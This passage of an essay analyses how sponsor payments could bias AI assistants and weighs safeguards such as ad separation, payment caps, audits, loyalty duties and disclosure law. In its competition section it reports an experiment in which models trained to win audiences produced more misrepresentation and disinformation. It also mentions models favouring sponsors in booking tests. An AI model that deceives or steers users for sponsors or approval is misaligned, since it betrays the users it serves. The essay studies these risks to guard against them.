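Users would probably gain most from measures that make biased answers expensive for the provider, such as outside audits backed by fines. Keeping ads separate from answers also helps, but some magazines and newspapers that claimed to follow the same principle still favoured their advertisers. Caps on payments can backfire, and disclosure rules work better for paid product mentions than for subtler influence.

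Each safeguard changes a different part of the menu auction.

| Safeguard | What it changes in the model |
|---|---|
| Separating ads from answers | Sponsors can't offer money for a particular answer |
| Competition and subscriptions | Bad advice costs the provider more business, so *a* rises |
| Caps on payments | Each sponsor's offers have an upper limit |
| A consumer body that bids | Users get a schedule of their own |
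| Audits and a duty of loyalty | A biased answer costs the provider more |
| Disclosure | Users can discount a sponsored answer, so it is worth less to the sponsor |

### Do walls between ads and answers hold?

In 1996, long before OpenAI made the same kind of promise, editors at several American personal finance magazines said in print that advertisers had no influence over their articles. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) tested this claim in *Do Ads Influence Editors?* by looking at coverage of mutual funds, which pool many people's savings to invest them.

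They looked at articles from 1997 to 2002 and asked whether a fund was more likely to get a favourable mention if its company had recently advertised in the same publication. They allowed for the fund's past returns, fees, size and ratings, and for how much the company advertised elsewhere.

| Publication | Share of ad revenue from mutual funds | Did advertisers' funds get more favourable mentions? |
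|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | Yes |
| SmartMoney | 16% | Yes |
| Money | 15% | Yes |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | No |
| New York Times | 1.1% | No |

Advertising seems to account for eight or nine of the 100 funds on Money's annual list, and for more than a fifth of the favourable mentions in the other two magazines. The bias may have been unconscious, and advertisers didn't need to ask for anything if editors knew who funded the magazines. A wall that stops sponsors from making explicit offers can therefore leave an unspoken contribution schedule in place.

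The three magazines depended much more on mutual fund ads than the newspapers did, which fits the model. But five publications are too few to rule out other explanations, and the Wall Street Journal column in the study mostly reported news and rarely made recommendations. Companies may also have advertised where readers already liked their funds, although the pattern remained after several checks for this.

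The bias towards advertisers' funds cost readers little, because those funds later performed about as well as the ones they displaced. A magazine choosing among hundreds of similar funds can favour an advertiser without giving much worse advice, but an assistant that favours a payday lender can do far more harm.

In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie and colleagues found that American newspapers also favoured advertisers on a matter of safety. Between 2000 and 2014, the newspapers gave less coverage to car recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Readers' tastes are an unlikely explanation, since readers want to hear about dangerous cars. Readers would also find this bias hard to notice, because nothing in the newspaper is false.

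Search engines are a closer precedent. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) described Google's prototype, which carried no ads, and predicted that ad-funded search engines would be biased towards advertisers. The prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. Brin and Page thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

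They also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to that search. If the search engine had been better, the airline wouldn't have needed the ad, and the search engine might have lost the revenue. An AI provider could likewise profit from unpaid answers that are slightly worse than they could be. A promise that payments don't change the answers wouldn't clearly rule this out.

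When the search engine OpenText sold the top places in its results, the outcry helped to end its business. Brin and Page predicted that the market would tolerate less obvious bias, such as a small ranking boost for friendly companies. Their company, Google, later sold labelled ads alongside its unpaid results.

A wall also doesn't stop a provider from favouring its own products. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for giving its own shopping comparison service an advantage in search results, though no advertiser had paid for that advantage. Qiu and Mei suggest disclosure for paid influence, competition law when a platform favours itself, and better security when outsiders manipulate what an assistant reads.

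The wall is still worth keeping, since without it sponsors could bid openly for answers. The magazine evidence suggests that it holds best when the provider doesn't depend on any one industry. With tens of thousands of advertisers, OpenAI can risk offending almost any single company, but it might hesitate to offend all the banks or all the airlines.

### Would competition and subscriptions help?

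Competition raises *a* if users leave an assistant that gives them bad advice. But users may choose the assistant whose advice sounds best, and training a model to sound good can make it less honest.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over simulated audiences. Another model simulated 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message, and the training reinforced the version the majority preferred. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives results for the training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

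| Share of messages with harmful content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

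Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave a bombing's death toll as 80, when the figure in the news article was at least 78.

The dishonesty didn't always win customers. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by two fifths, but the new pitches beat the old ones only about 50.5 percent of the time. Llama's pitches improved more, and real people preferred the new ones in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

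These models competed as sellers and campaigners, not as advisers whose users might come back, and most kinds of harmful content remained uncommon. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the AI systems that sponsors might use than about competition between assistants. But a provider that trains its assistant on users' ratings could run into the same problem, because users rate a reply before they know how the advice turned out.

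Subscriptions make the provider less dependent on sponsors, but few people buy them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite a report that 2 percent of households pay for generative AI, compared with 25 percent for streaming services.

Free users gain from other people's subscriptions only if everyone gets the same answers. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a dollar of harm to a subscriber costs the provider 50 cents in lost business, and a dollar of harm to a free user costs it 10 cents. For a shared answer, *a* is 0.14 if subscribers bear a tenth of the harm and 0.30 if they bear half. If the provider gives free users separate answers, *a* for those answers stays at 0.10 however many subscribers it has.

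Advice without advertising isn't always good either. Reuter and Zitzewitz also looked at Consumer Reports, which accepts no ads. The American stock funds it recommended underperformed similar funds by about 0.13 percentage points a month, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for risk.

A ban on ads would also have drawbacks for users. Ads pay for free access, and they can be informative, especially about a new company with few reviews for an assistant to find. Qiu and Mei point out that people with limited time may benefit when an assistant shows them relevant products. They also cite research in which people found answers with ads at least as helpful as answers without them. That is weak evidence of a benefit, since other research they cite found that people often didn't notice the ads.

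Providers can also help people shop without selling places in the results. Qiu and Mei report that Perplexity, an AI search company, lets American users buy products through its service and says advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products. There is therefore a much stronger case for labelled ads beside an answer than for payments that change the answer.

### Would a cap on payments help?

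*Campaign Finance Regulation with Competing Interest Groups* (Ujhelyi, 2008) adds contribution limits to a menu auction. Two groups want opposite policies, though a compromise would be best for them jointly. The politician cares mainly about money and considers welfare only to break ties. One of the paper's examples uses the following values.

| | Compromise | A's favourite | B's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
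| Worth to group A | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| Worth to group B | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Group B has only 8 to spend, and A has plenty. Without a cap, A offers slightly more than 8 for its favourite policy and wins. If the law caps each group's payment at 5, A can't outbid B. The groups' offers then add up to 5 for every policy, so the politician picks the compromise. Ujhelyi shows that any equal cap below both groups' budgets has this effect in a truthful equilibrium, if lobbies cost nothing to set up.

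Suppose that setting up a lobby costs A 6 and B 2. Without a cap, A sets one up and gets its favourite policy, while B stays out because it would lose. With a cap of 5, B can compete, so A can expect the compromise at best. The compromise is worth 5 to A, less than the cost of a lobby, so A stays out. B then gets its favourite, which has the lowest total value of the three policies.

In this example the two groups are still better off overall, because B's lobby costs less than A's. Ujhelyi shows elsewhere that a cap can reduce the total even after counting those savings. A cap can also create lobbying. In another example, neither group organises without a cap, because each would have to pay the politician too much. A low cap makes lobbying cheap enough for both to organise, and they can end up spending 15 on lobbies for the same compromise they had without the cap.

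Missouri's experience fits the idea that contribution caps help the weaker side. After the state introduced caps, business contributions to legislative candidates fell from $6.67 million in 2000 to $2.23 million in 2002, while those from labour unions fell only from $1.54 million to $1.30 million. Ujhelyi calls the interpretation of such examples speculative.

Ujhelyi also finds that a cap can change the outcome even when payments stay below it, because lobbies make their highest offers for policies they don't get. Few American political action committees give the legal maximum, but this is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the limits don't matter.

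For an AI assistant, a moderate cap would mostly help poorer sponsors against richer ones, but a very low cap could protect users directly. In the example of the two shoe companies, a biased answer costs users $4 million, which a provider with an *a* of 0.25 counts as $1 million. If no sponsor could pay that much, neither company could buy a biased answer on its own. The less a provider cares about users, the lower the cap must be. With an *a* of 0.05, it would have to be below $200,000. Sponsors that want the same bias could also buy it together by each paying the maximum.

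A cap on commissions would have a more predictable effect. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of a paid adviser, if the adviser's concern for the customer is again worth $10, a $2 cap would keep the threshold for recommending product A between 40 and 60 percent, close to the 50 percent an honest adviser would use. But the adviser would still have a reason to recommend buying something rather than nothing.

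### Who could act for users?

A consumer association that bid on behalf of all users could keep the answer neutral in the shoe example, but paying for neutral answers would reward a provider for being willing to sell biased ones. Consumer associations would be more useful if they tested answers for bias, particularly where a regulator could act on what they found.

With *a* at 0.25 and both shoe companies bidding, the joint payoff from the biased answer is $1 million higher than from the neutral one, so the provider would stay neutral if it expected to pay more than $1 million in fines for a biased answer. If auditors had a 10 percent chance of catching the bias, the fine would have to exceed $10 million, but it could be smaller if better tests raised that chance.

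Qiu and Mei set out what such an audit would need. An auditor should be able to tell that someone has intervened, identify which part of the system they changed, and estimate what the assistant would have said otherwise. Users or auditors should also be able to discount, refuse or reverse the effect.

Reuter and Zitzewitz could investigate magazines without the publishers' help because they could buy advertising data and read the same articles as everyone else. An assistant's answers are mostly private, so its auditors would need records of who paid, a large sample of answers, and a way to run the assistant without the sponsor's influence. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to keep a public archive of their ads, but such an archive doesn't show whether payments changed an assistant's answers.

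Another option is a duty of loyalty. In law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control, so the user would be the principal and the assistant the agent. Human agents owe their principals loyalty and must handle conflicts of interest properly. Desai and Riedl argue that computer scientists have left these duties out of their account of AI agents, and that developers should include them when training AI systems to follow human values. In one of their examples, someone asks an AI agent to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora. A loyal agent would choose the hotel that suits the traveller, even if another hotel paid a higher commission.

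Desai and Riedl prefer building loyalty into the software to applying agency law directly, because penalties and incentives designed for people don't work the same way on software. But a provider could still instruct a loyal model to favour a sponsor, and most models in the flight-booking tests followed such instructions. A duty of loyalty would therefore need to bind the company as well as shape the model's training.

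There is some precedent for holding companies responsible for what their software tells people. Desai and Riedl cite the case of Air Canada, which was held responsible for its chatbot's bad advice to a passenger. But that case concerned wrong information rather than divided loyalties. The law generally lets a principal consent to a conflict of interest, so a provider might try to obtain that consent in its terms of service. A useful duty for assistants would have to limit such consent, since few users read the terms.

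### What do disclosure rules cover?

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. El and Zou think that the invented silicone watch case could break this rule. The Commission's endorsement guides also call for disclosure of payments that readers wouldn't expect and that could affect their trust in a recommendation. In 2013 its staff told search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from unpaid ones, and in 2023 a staff article gave similar advice about generative AI. A provider that secretly took money to recommend a brand would therefore already face serious legal risk.

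In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that hide paid advertising or payments for a higher ranking, and the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and say who paid for them. Lawmakers wrote these rules for search results and for platforms that publish other people's content, so it is less certain that they apply to a chatbot's private reply.

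The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this disclosure doesn't show who paid for an answer. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which probably excludes steering someone to a slightly worse pair of running shoes.

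All these rules are easiest to apply when someone has paid the assistant to name a product. Qiu and Mei explain that disclosure becomes harder when a sponsor pays for a change in emphasis or an omission, because there is no single item to label. A general warning could cover the whole answer, but it wouldn't tell the user what was missing. Even with a warning and labels, more than half of the readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment chose a book the chatbot was promoting.

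Paid sources are another problem. A company that pays for a favourable review may have to disclose the payment on the web page, but the disclosure may not reach the assistant's user. Rules on commercial practices also don't fit a steel lobby that pays to persuade people to support a tariff. The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising may help, because it covers paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections.

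US state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). In Congress, a Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

MediaPost's *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (2026) describes a proposal that would require disclosure when AI-made material misleads people about the goods in an ad. The proposal concerns advertisers' use of AI to make ads and does not address payments to influence what an AI says.

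A rule on paid answers would need to cover payments that affect an assistant's training, instructions, sources or product rankings, whether the money goes to the provider or to someone else. It could also require tools and publishers to label paid material in a form software can read, and require assistants to pass that information on to the user.

Such a rule would have drawbacks. Ujhelyi warns that disclosure requirements can make it more expensive for a group to take part, and so keep one side out. A large hotel chain could easily afford the paperwork, but a small hotel might give up advertising, which would leave the chain with less competition. An exemption for small payments would reduce this problem if large sponsors couldn't qualify by splitting up their spending.
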